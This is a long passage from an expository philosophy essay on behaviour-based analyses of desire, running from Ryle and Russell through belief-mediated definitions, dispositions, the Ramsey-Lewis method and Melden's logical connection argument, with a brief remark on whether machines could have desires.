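# Desire, behaviour and the attribution of goals to AI systems

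## What it means to analyse desire in terms of behaviour

Desire is the state of wanting something to be the case. Most explanations of what people do involve desire, and philosophers of mind, action and ethics all rely on the notion, but they disagree about what a desire is. According to the most widely held account, the action-based theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about.

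The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea, to show how much accompanies a desire. Nora will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't do so yet, she will feel an urge to. She enjoys the thought of tea, is bothered by not having it, and keeps thinking about it. She also judges that tea would be a good idea.

Nobody disputes that these things tend to go together. The dispute is over which of them, if any, the desire consists in. A person with measles has a virus, a rash and a temperature, and the rash is only an effect: someone could have the infection without it. Nora's tendency to go and get tea might be like the rash, one more product of a state that lies elsewhere. Or it might be the state itself. Action-based theorists take the latter view, and for them the pleasure and the wandering attention are the rash. If Nora were disposed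 to get herself tea and felt nothing whatever about it, she would want it all the same. (Rival theories put pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or a learning mechanism at the centre instead.)

Action has a privileged place in accounts of desire largely because of a picture, going back to David Hume, in which desire and belief produce action together. Nora's desire for tea gets her out of her chair, and her belief that there is tea in the cupboard determines where she looks. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that this picture characterises desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling. This makes action seem central to desire, but it does not yet show that there is nothing more to having a desire than being in a state that plays this role.

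### What an analysis claims

To analyse a concept is to say what it takes for something to fall under it, traditionally by giving necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, a grandmother is the mother of a parent. This condition is necessary because every grandmother meets it, and sufficient because anyone who meets it is a grandmother. The simplest action-based analysis of desire has the same form. On this analysis, an organism desires *p*, where *p* stands for some state of affairs, if and only if the organism is disposed to act so as to bring *p* about. A critic can challenge the analysis by describing either a desire that involves no such disposition or such a disposition that involves no desire.

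An analysis also has to say what something consists in, not just what always accompanies it. Perhaps every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, but having a heart does not consist in having kidneys. Action-based theorists claim that desiring consists in being disposed to act.

An analysis of desire in terms of behaviour is an account of what we mean when we say that Nora wants tea. We test it by considering cases, including invented ones, and asking whether the description still makes sense. This differs from an empirical claim such as "Most people who want tea in the morning drink some within the hour", which a survey could refute. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) was explicit that he had no new information about minds to offer. He compared most of us to people who know their way about their own parish but could not draw a map of it. We apply words like "wants" and "vain"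 competently every day, and the philosopher's task is to work out how they relate to one another.

Another method is closer to how chemists discovered that water is H₂O, a fact no one needs to know to learn the word "water". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder start with the familiar effects of desire and look to neuroscience for whatever produces them. Both arrive at the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, though Morillo thinks its activity is pleasure and Schroeder thinks it is a kind of unconscious learning. On Schroeder's theory, a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel might still have desires, so long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. Many people find that absurd, but their reaction counts for less under this method, because an intuition about an imaginary creature is good evidence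 about our concept of desire and much weaker evidence about what a scientific investigation will find desire to be.

### Attitudes, dispositions and direction of fit

The use of *p* in the analysis assumes that desires are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, as when someone believes, doubts or wants *that it will rain*. People say that Nora wants tea, and seldom that she wants it to be the case that she drinks some, but presumably she would be satisfied only by drinking some fairly soon, and not by just possessing a cup or drinking one some day. If so, the object of her desire is a state of affairs, even if she mentions only a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to an owl that wants a vole, in answer to the worry that animals cannot grasp propositions. The exact proposition can be hard to specify, though. If the tea turns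 out to be stale or laced with arsenic, Nora may protest that she did not get what she wanted, even though she probably had neither possibility in mind.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A lump of sugar is soluble even while it is dry, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Ryle observed that most dispositions we ascribe to people are loose. We still say that a man knows French if he fails to respond when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. Likewise, Nora can want tea while stuck on a train that has none. Ryle also observed that some dispositions show themselves in one kind of act and others in many. A cigarette-smoker smokes cigarettes, but a grocer performs no single act of "grocing"; he sells sugar, weighs tea and wraps butter. Wanting tea is more like being a grocer. It can show itself in boiling a kettle, asking a waiter or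 walking to the shop, and we should not expect to find a further act of wanting besides these.

Since Nora can both believe and want the same thing, something other than the proposition must separate the two states. Philosophers usually say that they differ in direction of fit. If Nora believes that there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, her belief is mistaken and she should change it. If she *wants* there to be milk in the fridge and there isn't, she has made no mistake, and the fridge needs to change. The contrast derives from an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which she used to discuss practical knowledge. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if both say butter and the man comes home with margarine, he made a mistake in what he bought and the detective made one in what he wrote down.

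Philosophers still disagree about what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means. Some give it a normative reading, on which beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit our desires. Others give it a causal reading, on which the world tends to produce true beliefs and desires tend to produce the states of affairs that would satisfy them. The causal reading is already close to an action-based theory of desire, so arguing from direction of fit to that theory risks assuming the conclusion. The word "desire" creates a similar risk. The summary in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use it as a technical term for any mental state that motivates, which makes "desires move us to act" true by stipulation. The analysis is interesting only if it holds for what Nora ordinarily means when she says that she would like some tea.

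### Anscombe's remark and Ryle's programme

Expositions of the action-based theory often start from Anscombe's sentence "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." The idea is appealing because an onlooker can tell that a toddler straining towards a biscuit wants it, even though the toddler cannot say so.

Anscombe's remark concerns only one sense of "wanting", in which people cannot want just any state of affairs that they can describe. She held that one cannot describe volition without reference to what the agent knows through the senses, so a plant that bends towards a window is not, in her sense, trying to get light. She also thought that one can always ask a man who wants something what he wants it for, or what is desirable about it, until his answer shows the good he sees in it. Wanting therefore involves more than trying to get, though the concept begins there. Her word "sign"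 also suggests that the two are different, since a sign is ordinarily distinct from what it is a sign of.

Ryle's programme was more sweeping. He rejected the "official doctrine", inherited from Descartes, that each person has two histories, a public one of the body and a private one of the mind, which only that person can inspect. On this doctrine, "Nora wants tea" reports an episode in her private history, so her friends can never be sure that it is true. Ryle objected that teachers, magistrates and friends regularly find out people's motives and know how to correct their mistakes about them. He traced the doctrine to a category mistake. A visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories makes such a mistake if he then asks where the University is, expecting another building. Ryle argued that theorists of mind make the same error when they look for a further event behind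 what a person does and says.

Ryle's alternative was to treat many mental words as words for dispositions. He argued that "want" and "desire" do not stand for pangs, itchings or gnawings. When a man passes the salt out of politeness, his neighbour's request makes him do it at that moment, much as the impact of a stone makes a glass break when it does. His politeness corresponds to the brittleness of the glass. It is his inclination to pass the salt when someone wants it, and to do many similar things. Ryle concluded that motives are not the kind of thing that can be causes, which many later philosophers have rejected. But he also held that to ascribe a motive to people is to describe what they tend to try to do or bring about, which is very nearly the action-based theory of desire.

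Readers disagree about whether this makes Ryle a behaviourist. He expected readers to call him one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, and they did. The blog essay *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) contrasts two recent readers. Jason Stanley thinks Ryle held that statements about the mind translate without loss into statements about what a person would do in various circumstances, while Julia Tanney denies that he was any sort of behaviourist. Ryle's wording fits Tanney's reading rather better. He describes dispositions "to do and feel", and the doing consists of trying, heeding and taking care. Explaining "Nora wants tea" as "Nora tends to try to get tea" tells us something useful about wanting, but it still uses mental terms rather than describing only bodily movements.

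### Three claims about desire and behaviour

The claim that desire is "a matter of behaviour" can mean at least three things, and someone who argues for a weak version can easily end up believing a strong one.

The evidential claim is that behaviour is evidence for desire. For example, if Nora fills the kettle, she probably wants tea. Nearly everyone can accept this claim, including people who think desires are private feelings, because it leaves open what a desire is. The inference can still be wrong, since Nora may be making tea for a guest.

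The conceptual claim is that the concept of desire refers to behaviour, so that nobody could fully explain what wanting is without mentioning action. This claim is stronger, but it still allows desire and behaviour to be two separate things. The concept of a poison, for example, refers to illness and death, and someone who had no idea that poisons do harm would not have the concept. But the poison itself is a chemical substance that exists whether or not anyone swallows it. Desire could similarly be an inner state, perhaps a state of the brain, that we pick out by the actions it typically produces. This is compatible with Pettit's description of desire by its job, and with functionalist theories, which identify a mental state by its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects.

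According to the constitutive claim, a desire is just a set of dispositions to behave. Once we know everything Nora would do in every circumstance, there is no further fact about whether she wants tea. Analytical behaviourists base this position on a thesis about meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism defines their view, mental terms can and should be translated into behavioural ones. In *Behaviourism, analytic*, Braddon-Mitchell (1998) gives the example of a man called Brad, whose jealousy, on this view, is just his tendency to behave jealously. Braddon-Mitchell objects that the feeling could then not cause the behaviour, since nothing causes itself.

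To distinguish the claims, suppose Nora has a twin who shares all her dispositions to behave, and someone suggests that Nora wants tea but the twin does not. If the constitutive claim is true, this suggestion is incoherent. A philosopher who accepts only the conceptual claim can allow it, if whatever produces the twin's behaviour is the wrong kind of state to be a desire. Someone who accepts only the evidential claim will find nothing puzzling in it, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

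The action-based theory is a version of the constitutive claim, but its more careful forms also include the agent's beliefs, so they do not reduce desire to behaviour alone. Anscombe's remark supports at most the conceptual claim. Even if the constitutive claim is true, an observer cannot infer a desire from a single act, because dispositions cover situations that never arise and the observer sees only a sample of the behaviour they would produce.

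If the constitutive claim is true, a machine that behaves suitably across enough situations wants things, whatever its inner workings. If only the evidential claim is true, such a machine could still want nothing.

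## Building the definition from actions, beliefs and dispositions

If desires are dispositions to behave, a definition of desire must specify which behaviour goes with each desire. The obvious early attempts don't work, and the current version is easiest to understand once we see why they fail.

### Russell's behaviour cycles

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell proposed to use the word "hunger" for a pattern of observable behaviour, leaving the animal's state of mind out of it. A hungry animal is restless. It goes to places where there is often food, sniffs about, and heads straight for any food it senses. When it has eaten enough, it calms down and may go to sleep. Russell began with animals because we seem able to tell what they want although we can observe only what they do. He thought people had desire almost completely backwards when they supposed, as they commonly do,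 that it starts with the thought of something absent, such as food, and that this thought sets them moving.

He then generalised, defining a "behaviour-cycle" as a series of an animal's voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The "purpose" of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. The animal "desires" that purpose while the cycle lasts.

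This definition does not require the animal to have any idea of its goal, and Russell counted that in its favour. A bird building its first nest can hardly foresee the chicks it will raise, so he thought it takes each step from an impulse to take that step. Discomfort, which he described as "a push, not a pull", keeps the cycle going. He thought people work the same way, except that they often have beliefs about what will relieve the discomfort. Russell called a desire conscious when it comes with a true belief about its purpose, and he thought people could easily get the purpose wrong. One of his examples was people who punish those they hate while sincerely believing they are trying to reform them.

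Wittgenstein objected with the example of a man who wants to eat an apple but loses his appetite when someone punches him in the stomach. The punch ends his search and brings quiet, so by Russell's definition it was what he wanted. Wittgenstein also complained that Russell's usage makes nonsense of the ordinary remark that someone wished for an apple but a pear satisfied him.

Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had himself used much the same argument eight years earlier against William James's theory of knowledge. Russell imagines setting off to look for his dog in the next street, falling into a coal-cellar on the way, and finding that the dog has fallen in too. He has found the dog, but nobody would say he knew where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so Russell's theory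 of desire implies that he wanted to fall into a cellar.

Russell's definition contains the word "tending", so he could reply that searches for apples do not *tend* to end in punches. Griffin answers that we can't work out how apple-seeking tends to end until we have collected some cases of it, and Russell has no way to collect them, because on his theory an episode counts as apple-seeking only because of how such episodes tend to end. The reply also gives the wrong result for people who usually fail at what they try to do. A police force that rarely catches criminals would want them to escape, and nobody who has tried to build a perpetual motion machine would have wanted one.

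Russell's exception for accidents does not help much either. If a bottle slips from a man's hand and smashes just as he is about to drink, we call it an accident because we already take him to have wanted the drink. I think Griffin's best case is one that involves no accident. Someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple. Until the last moment, their movements are exactly those of a person who came for an apple.

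Russell mistakenly inferred the object of a desire from how an episode of behaviour happens to end. The person at the fruit bowl wanted a banana from the start, and the natural explanation is that they would have eaten one if it had been there. Griffin thinks Russell's naturalism kept him from appealing to what would have happened in other circumstances, which later definitions do freely.

### Bringing in belief

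On the simple action-based analysis, to desire *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that bring *p* about. This analysis gets both fruit cases right, since the man who lost his appetite had no tendency to get himself punched. It also covers desires that lead to no action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and doesn't feel like going shopping. She is still disposed to act in ways that would get her one.

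The simple analysis counts too many things as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that results in stuttering, so the analysis implies that she wants to stutter, though she may want very much not to. Replying that she does not act *so as to* stutter does not solve the problem. If "so as to" means "in order to", the analysis explains wanting by acting for a purpose, which is very close to what it was meant to explain. If it means only "with the result that", she still meets the condition.

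The usual repair is to include the agent's beliefs in the definition, so that to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will probably lead to *p*. This version is most closely associated with Michael Smith, through *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose Janet wants a mango. She is disposed to go to the fridge if she thinks there is one in it, to the shop if she thinks the shop sells them, and to her friend if she thinks her friend has one to spare. These actions have little in common as movements, but they count as signs of the same desire because she believes that each would get her a mango.

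Stuttering does not depend on belief in this way. Suppose the woman comes to believe that coffee makes her stutter worse. If she wanted to stutter, she would now have some disposition to drink more of it. In fact she will probably give it up.

The repair also covers the inventor of the perpetual motion machine, who is disposed to do what he *believes* will keep the wheel turning forever, even though that belief is false. Robert Stalnaker built the same idea into his definition in *Inquiry* (1984), which is reproduced in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018). A person who desires that *P* is disposed to do things that would tend to make *P* the case if all their beliefs were true. If Nora reaches for an empty tea caddy that she thinks has tea in it, we should ask what her reaching would achieve if there were tea inside.

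Stalnaker defined belief in a matching way. A person who believes that *P* is disposed to do things that would tend to get them what they want, whatever that is, if *P* and the rest of their beliefs were true. Nora's reaching for the caddy is a sign that she believes it contains tea, because she wants tea and reaching would get her some if the belief were true. Desire is therefore defined partly in terms of belief, and belief partly in terms of desire, which looks suspicious and has drawn much criticism.

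The word "whatever" also raises a smaller difficulty. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) describes Millie, who is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She could easily get that milk, but she has no disposition to drink it. Read literally, with *p* as "Millie drinks milk", the definition implies that she does not want to drink milk.

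One could answer that Millie spoke loosely and really wants *fresh* milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that she need not retract what she said. She wants to drink milk and she wants to drink fresh milk, much as a man who lives in the Marais also lives in Paris. They conclude that drinking milk would satisfy her desire only if it came about in certain ways. A defender of the definition can accept this and say that *p* stands for whatever would really satisfy the desire, even though people often state only part of it. But then we can no longer infer exactly which disposition to expect of Millie from what she says she wants.

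### What it is to be disposed

All of these definitions rely on the word "disposed", which needs explaining. The obvious explanation uses a conditional, just as sugar is soluble if it would dissolve when put in water. Perhaps Nora wants tea if she would make some when she believed she could. Philosophers once took this sort of translation for granted, but most have given it up.

Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, uses standard examples about a sorcerer to show why a disposition such as fragility is not equivalent to a conditional such as "it would break if struck". Suppose the sorcerer is watching over a fragile glass and would change its structure the moment anyone struck it, so that it did not break. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Philosophers call this a finkish disposition. If the sorcerer instead left the structure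 alone and put a protective coating on the glass in time, he would mask its fragility. The conditional can also be true when the disposition is missing. If the sorcerer would make a paper cup fragile whenever someone was about to strike it, the cup would break if struck, but until then it only mimics fragility.

In ordinary life, too, what someone wants can differ from what they would accept if offered it. A contrary child may want the last biscuit only until his mother offers it to him, which makes his desire finkish. Nora may want a second cup of tea but be too polite to accept one, so her manners mask her desire. And a visitor who doesn't yet want tea may start to want some on hearing the word, so he would drink it if his host offered.

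One response is to keep talking about dispositions without trying to translate them into statements about what the agent would do. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute something like this to Smith. On their reading, he takes a desire's functional role to be a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, and these dispositions are related to statements about what the agent would do but probably not the same as them.

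This avoids the counterexamples, but the definition can more easily become trivial. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if we are generous enough about the circumstances in which a disposition would show itself, everyone with a desire trivially has the disposition, because other things being equal they would bring about what they want if they could. The theorist therefore has to limit the circumstances, which is hard because the list of things that could stop Nora from making tea has no obvious end and includes many of her other beliefs and desires.

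Schlosser also points to the idea of a causal basis, from recent work on dispositions. The causal basis of a glass's fragility is its molecular structure, which is there even while the coating protects the glass. In the same way, something in Nora, presumably in her brain, grounds her tendency to get tea even while she holds back out of politeness. Causal bases can also interfere with one another. A man who tends to fall asleep when tired may lie awake because the effects of too much coffee are interfering with whatever normally sends him to sleep. So an account of desire that started from outward behaviour now gives an important role to states inside the agent.

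### Strength of desire

Desires can also conflict. Nora wants tea, but she also wants to stay under her blanket, and whichever she does seems to show which she wants more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the usual definition more carefully. One desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it rather than the other when she believes that a different action would satisfy each and that she cannot satisfy both, and all else is equal.

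The conditions about belief matter. If Nora stays under the blanket because she thinks the caddy is empty, we learn nothing about how badly she wants tea.

This definition only ranks desires. To find out *how much* stronger one is than another, decision theorists look at preferences between gambles, using a result that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). Suppose Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to nothing. We give tea the value 1 and nothing the value 0. We then offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives her tea with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, and adjust *q* until she has no preference between them. If this happens at *q* = 0.7, then coffee has a value of 0.7 for her, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This calculation assumes that she believes the odds we gave her, so here too we learn about her desires by taking her beliefs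 for granted.

Action-based theories face a difficulty even when beliefs are not in question. A father who wants his daughter Cecilia to do well is probably more disposed to act for her benefit when he is cheerful, when he is wide awake, and when the benefit will come today rather than next month. It would be odd to say that he cares less about her welfare whenever he gets sleepy. More plausibly, his desire stays the same but is sometimes more able to affect what he does. An action-based theorist can appeal to the phrase "all else is equal", but then has to say which of the father's moods sets the standard. This is less of a problem for theories that tie desire to many effects, because they do not have to measure its strength by any single one.

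### The circularity objection

In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected to behaviourism on the grounds that belief and desire depend on each other. Godfrey-Smith, in *Materialism, Then and Now*, quotes the key passage from Geach's *Mental Acts* (1957). Ryle had written of a gardener's rain-expecting behaviour, and Geach replied that we can recognise it as rain-expecting only because we assume that the gardener wants the garden to do well. A corrupt servant who wanted to ruin the garden might expect rain just as firmly and behave quite differently. Geach's other example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Johnson may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell, and nobody could have told from this that he expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

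The same problem arises for desire. Suppose Nora opens the fridge in her kitchen and leaves the door open. She may want the room to be cooler, and believe that the cold air from the fridge will cool it. But she may also want the room to be *warmer*, and believe, correctly, that a fridge running with its door open puts more heat into a room than it takes out. There are four combinations to consider:

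| | Believes an open fridge cools the room | Believes an open fridge warms the room |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the room cooler** | Opens it | Leaves it shut |
| **Wants the room warmer** | Leaves it shut | Opens it |

Her action rules out two of the four combinations of desire and belief. The other two have opposite desires and opposite beliefs, and both fit the action equally well. We could wait to see whether she opens a window, but that would be evidence that she wants the room cooler only if she believes it is colder outside. We could ask her, but then we have to assume that she wants to tell the truth and uses the word "cooler" as we do.

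This is a practical difficulty for an observer, and knowing more about Nora will often help. It is worse for analytical behaviourists, because their translation of "Nora wants the room cooler" has to mention what she believes. Translating the belief then requires them to mention what she wants, so they never arrive at a statement about behaviour alone.

A dispositional account could hold that each belief and desire has its own typical behaviour, which other mental states sometimes block, as a coating can keep a fragile glass from breaking. Godfrey-Smith denies that beliefs have any such typical behaviour. Two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may behave in any number of different ways, depending on what they want and what else they believe. Even on a quiz show with a million dollars at stake, a contestant who suspects a trick, or who thinks the money would corrupt her,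 will not give the expected answer. Schlosser similarly holds that the link with desire is part of what makes a state a belief, so the possibility of not wanting to say what one believes is more than an exception to a rule about belief.

Desires are slightly easier to tie to particular actions. Godfrey-Smith allows that some, such as wanting to shut one's eyes, aim only at an act, and these seem to lead to the act without much help from belief. Most desires depend more on belief. Wanting to get to work on time, for example, could lead to almost any action, given the right beliefs.

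Smith proposed a test in 1994 that might let us tell beliefs from desires without circularity. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to endure and to dispose the person to bring *p* about. In *Belief & Desire* (2000), Petersson accepts that this is true of most beliefs but doubts that it picks out desires in general. Hume observed that the absence of a thing sometimes weakens our feeling for it. Some desires also persist when we can see that we have what we want, as when a happy person is disposed to stay in the same state. So the test describes a common pattern, but we still need another way to say what a desire is.

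### Armstrong's inner causes

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), David Armstrong kept much of behaviourism but held that mental states are inner causes of behaviour. According to the formula that Godfrey-Smith quotes, the concept of a mental state is primarily that of "a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". We identify such a state by the behaviour it is apt to cause, but Armstrong expected science to discover that it is a state of the nervous system. He added that some mental states are also apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus, but he treated this as secondary.

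Armstrong therefore did not have to identify Nora's desire with her tendency to open the fridge. Godfrey-Smith argues, however, that this does not escape Chisholm and Geach's objection. The behaviour that a desire for a cooler room is apt to bring about still depends on Nora's beliefs, even if the desire is a state inside her head. Armstrong did say that other desires may inhibit a desire from producing action, but that again treats the problem as one of interference.

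Armstrong explained perception differently. A baby that can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can sort the blocks if it wants to. Armstrong compared its perception to a key, which lets its owner open a door, though the owner may never use it. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is sensible but that it abandons Armstrong's formula that mental states bring about behaviour, since perception on this account only makes behaviour possible.

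Frank Ramsey had found a way forward decades earlier, in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want, and he treated both belief and desire as matters of degree. In his model, a person weights the value of each outcome by her confidence that it will happen. If a traveller would walk 100 yards out of her way to ask for directions but not 120, that limit is informative in this model because it depends on both how unsure she is of her route and how much she minds getting lost.

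In Ramsey's model, a whole profile of beliefs and desires produces behaviour, and no single belief or desire has behavioural consequences of its own. Godfrey-Smith adds that this does not reduce the mind to behaviour. Ramsey's method relies on a person's choices between imaginary prospects, and whether those choices reflect her real preferences again depends on what else she believes and wants.

### Defining belief and desire together

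If neither state can be defined before the other, perhaps we can define them at the same time, much as we solve a pair of equations. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 does not determine *x* unless we know *y*, and neither does *x* − *y* = 4, but together they determine that *x* is 7 and *y* is 3.

David Lewis showed in 1972 how to do something similar for mental states, with a technique that he took from another of Ramsey's papers. Philosophers sometimes call it the Ramsey-Lewis method. It starts with a theory that uses mental words freely. For Nora's kitchen, a very small theory might run as follows:

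*Overheating tends to cause a desire for a cooler room. Contact with cold air from an open fridge tends to cause a belief that opening the fridge cools the room. The desire and the belief together tend to cause the person to open the fridge.*

Next, we take out the mental words and put a variable in place of each state:

*Overheating tends to cause x. Contact with cold air from an open fridge tends to cause y. Together, x and y tend to cause the person to open the fridge.*

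Call this description *R*(*x*, *y*). We then say that there are states that fit it, using the logical symbol ∃, which means "there is some":

∃*x* ∃*y* *R*(*x*, *y*)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It claims that a person has two inner states that stand in these relations to heat, cold air, movement and each other, and it says nothing about what the states are made of. From it we get both definitions at once:

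*S* wants the room cooler if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* (*R*(*x*, *y*) and *S* is in *x*).

*S* believes that opening the fridge cools the room if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* (*R*(*x*, *y*) and *S* is in *y*).

Neither definition has a mental word on its right-hand side, so they are no longer circular. The definition of the desire still refers to the belief, but only as "some state *y*" with certain causes and effects.

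The clauses about what causes these states, which Armstrong treated as secondary, also let us distinguish the two combinations that we could not tell apart by Nora's action. A desire for a warmer room and a belief that an open fridge warms it would lead her to open the door too, so both combinations would fit a theory that contained only the clause about opening the fridge. But overheating does not normally make people want more heat, and contact with cold air does not normally convince them that its source is a heater.

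A theory with three clauses is far too small, because some states that we would never call desires could also satisfy it. A serious version would add that *x* tends to make someone open a window if they believe that it is cold outside, switch on a fan if they believe that the fan works, and so on, with a new variable for each further state. It would also include competing desires. Schlosser illustrates the method with pain, which tends to result from damage to the body and to cause wincing, a desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do so. In the definition of pain, that desire and that belief appear only as *x*₂ and *x*₃.

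The resulting view is functionalism. A functionalist need not choose between action and the other things that usually accompany a desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, pleasure, attention and a tendency to think well of the thing wanted can all be part of a desire's functional role, and a state counts as a desire if it plays enough of that role. This makes the account less strict but also vaguer, since functionalists rarely list everything in the role or say how much of it is enough.

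### How much of the definition is still behavioural

Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the Ramsey-Lewis method, though most philosophers have assumed they cannot because it refers to inner states, which behaviourists reject. A behaviourist who accepts that dispositions have causal bases can let *x* and *y* stand for the bases of dispositions to behave. These bases may be states of a part of the person, such as the brain, while the disposition still belongs to the whole person. The bases can also affect and mask one another, as the method requires. Schlosser suggests that people missed this because they thought of dispositions as conditionals about the whole person, which gave them nothing to substitute for the variables.

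On his account, behaviourists and functionalists disagree mainly about representation. Functionalists typically hold that some inner states represent things, such as the room being cooler. Behaviourists hold that only the whole person has beliefs and desires *about* anything, and has them because of how he or she is disposed to behave.

The argument seems to work, but the position it defends differs from Ryle's, and Armstrong would have accepted most of it. Ryle denied that motives are causes, whereas Schlosser's behaviourist accepts that something inside Nora causes her to open the fridge, and that we need to refer to it to say what she wants.

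Schlosser himself thinks behaviourism fails. He has one objection based on inner speech and another based on desire, which is that most desires aim at outcomes rather than particular actions. Someone may have decided to move to another town without having any idea how to do it. No type of behaviour corresponds to moving to another town, and if she has no beliefs yet about what would help, even the belief-mediated definition does not specify anything she would be disposed to do.

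A defender could reply that she is surely disposed to find out, by looking at rents, asking friends and reading about schools. This seems right, but these activities have nothing in common as behaviour. We group them because they would all help her to move, so we have to mention her goal to say what the disposition is. Schlosser thinks that only an inner representation of the goal could explain the grouping. A behaviourist will say that the pattern in her behaviour is enough, and it is not obvious how to settle the disagreement without already assuming one of the two views.

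Behaviour therefore plays a smaller part in the Ramsey-Lewis definition than in the simple analysis. It comes in at one edge of the network, and apart from a few cases like wanting to shut one's eyes, no desire has its own kind of behaviour. The definition also requires the agent to have two internal states, *x* and *y*, each with its own causes, that together produce the action.

The Ramsey-Lewis definition gives a different answer about Nora's twin, who shares all her dispositions to behave. Suppose, as in the kind of example Ned Block made famous, that the twin's movements all come from one enormous inner list that pairs every possible situation with a movement. She opens the fridge whenever Nora would, but she has no separate states that play the parts of the desire and the belief, so by this definition she does not want the room to be cooler. Someone who accepts the definition can still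 say that explaining what wanting is requires mentioning what people do, but not that knowing everything Nora would do is enough to know what she wants.

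## Whether a conceptual tie to action stops desires from being causes

Under the Ramsey-Lewis definition, a desire is a state that combines with a belief to cause action. In the 1950s and 1960s, many philosophers thought that no desire could fit this definition. They held that wanting tea is connected by meaning to trying to get tea, so wanting tea could not cause Nora to fill the kettle. They argued that people find out what causes what by observing the world, and that reflecting on what words mean cannot show that one thing will bring about another.

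According to the logical connection argument, desires cannot cause actions because the two are conceptually tied. Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, separates several versions of the argument that its supporters and critics had often treated as one. All the versions share the conclusion that actions have no psychological causes. Someone who accepts that conclusion can still say that Nora filled the kettle because she wanted tea, but must deny that "because" means the same thing here as in "The glass broke because a stone hit it."

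### Melden's argument

The argument starts from a principle that philosophers take from Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume held that a cause and its effect are entirely distinct, so that however closely we examine one of them, we cannot infer from it that the other exists. A spark may make petrol vapour explode, but there is no contradiction in supposing that the spark occurs and nothing follows. A. I. Melden applied this principle to desire in *Free Action* (1961), and his argument runs roughly as follows:

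1. A cause and its effect are distinct existences, so it is conceivable that either could occur without the other.
2. If two things are distinct in this way, it must be possible to describe each without mentioning the other.
3. We can describe a desire only by mentioning what it is a desire to do or to get.
4. Therefore a desire does not cause the action of doing or getting that thing.

Melden attacked the idea that a desire is an inner push, such as a feeling of tension, that sets the body moving. We can describe a feeling of tension without mentioning anything else, but he wrote of desire that "no account is intelligible that does not refer us to the thing desired". If Nora told her friends that she had a desire, but not for anything, they would not understand her. Melden concluded that people who treat desires as inner causes contradict themselves.

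He also thought that such people explain nothing. He made this point about volitions, the acts of will that some philosophers say cause every voluntary movement. If all we can say about a volition is that it produces a certain movement, then "The volition produced the movement" means only that whatever produced the movement produced it.

Melden also argued that if desires were connected to actions only as causes to effects, it would be conceivable that no desire had ever led anyone to try to do anything, an idea he found incoherent. Cam replies that the idea seems intelligible, though false. Some philosophers have believed that mental states never affect what the body does, and we understand what they believe. Cam adds that Melden is badly placed to call the idea incoherent, since he himself concludes that desires do not cause actions. Melden could answer that he denied only that desires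 are causes in Hume's sense, not that people act because of what they want, but he would then need another account of "because".

### Describing a desire without its object

Taken literally, premise 3 is false, because we can refer to a desire by saying when it occurred. Cam gives the example of raising a bedroom blind and later speaking of "the volition I had at 7.34 this morning", a phrase that mentions neither the blind nor the arm. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, similarly refers to the desire that Isolde, the heroine of the legend, had yesterday evening. If desires are brain states, each also has a neurological description, even if nobody can supply it yet.

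Melden's defenders can say that these descriptions are too thin, since they do not tell us which desire it was. We can add that the desire was strong or fleeting, but Melden pointed out that such words fit a desire for wine and a desire for caviar equally well. He therefore needed a more demanding version of premise 2. Cam distinguishes four things that it might require of a cause:

- We can describe it in some way other than as "the cause of" its effect.
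- We can describe it without referring to its effect at all.
- We can describe it by its intrinsic properties, meaning those it has in itself and not through its relations to other things.
- Its intrinsic properties are enough to tell us what kind of thing it is and to distinguish it from others of that kind.

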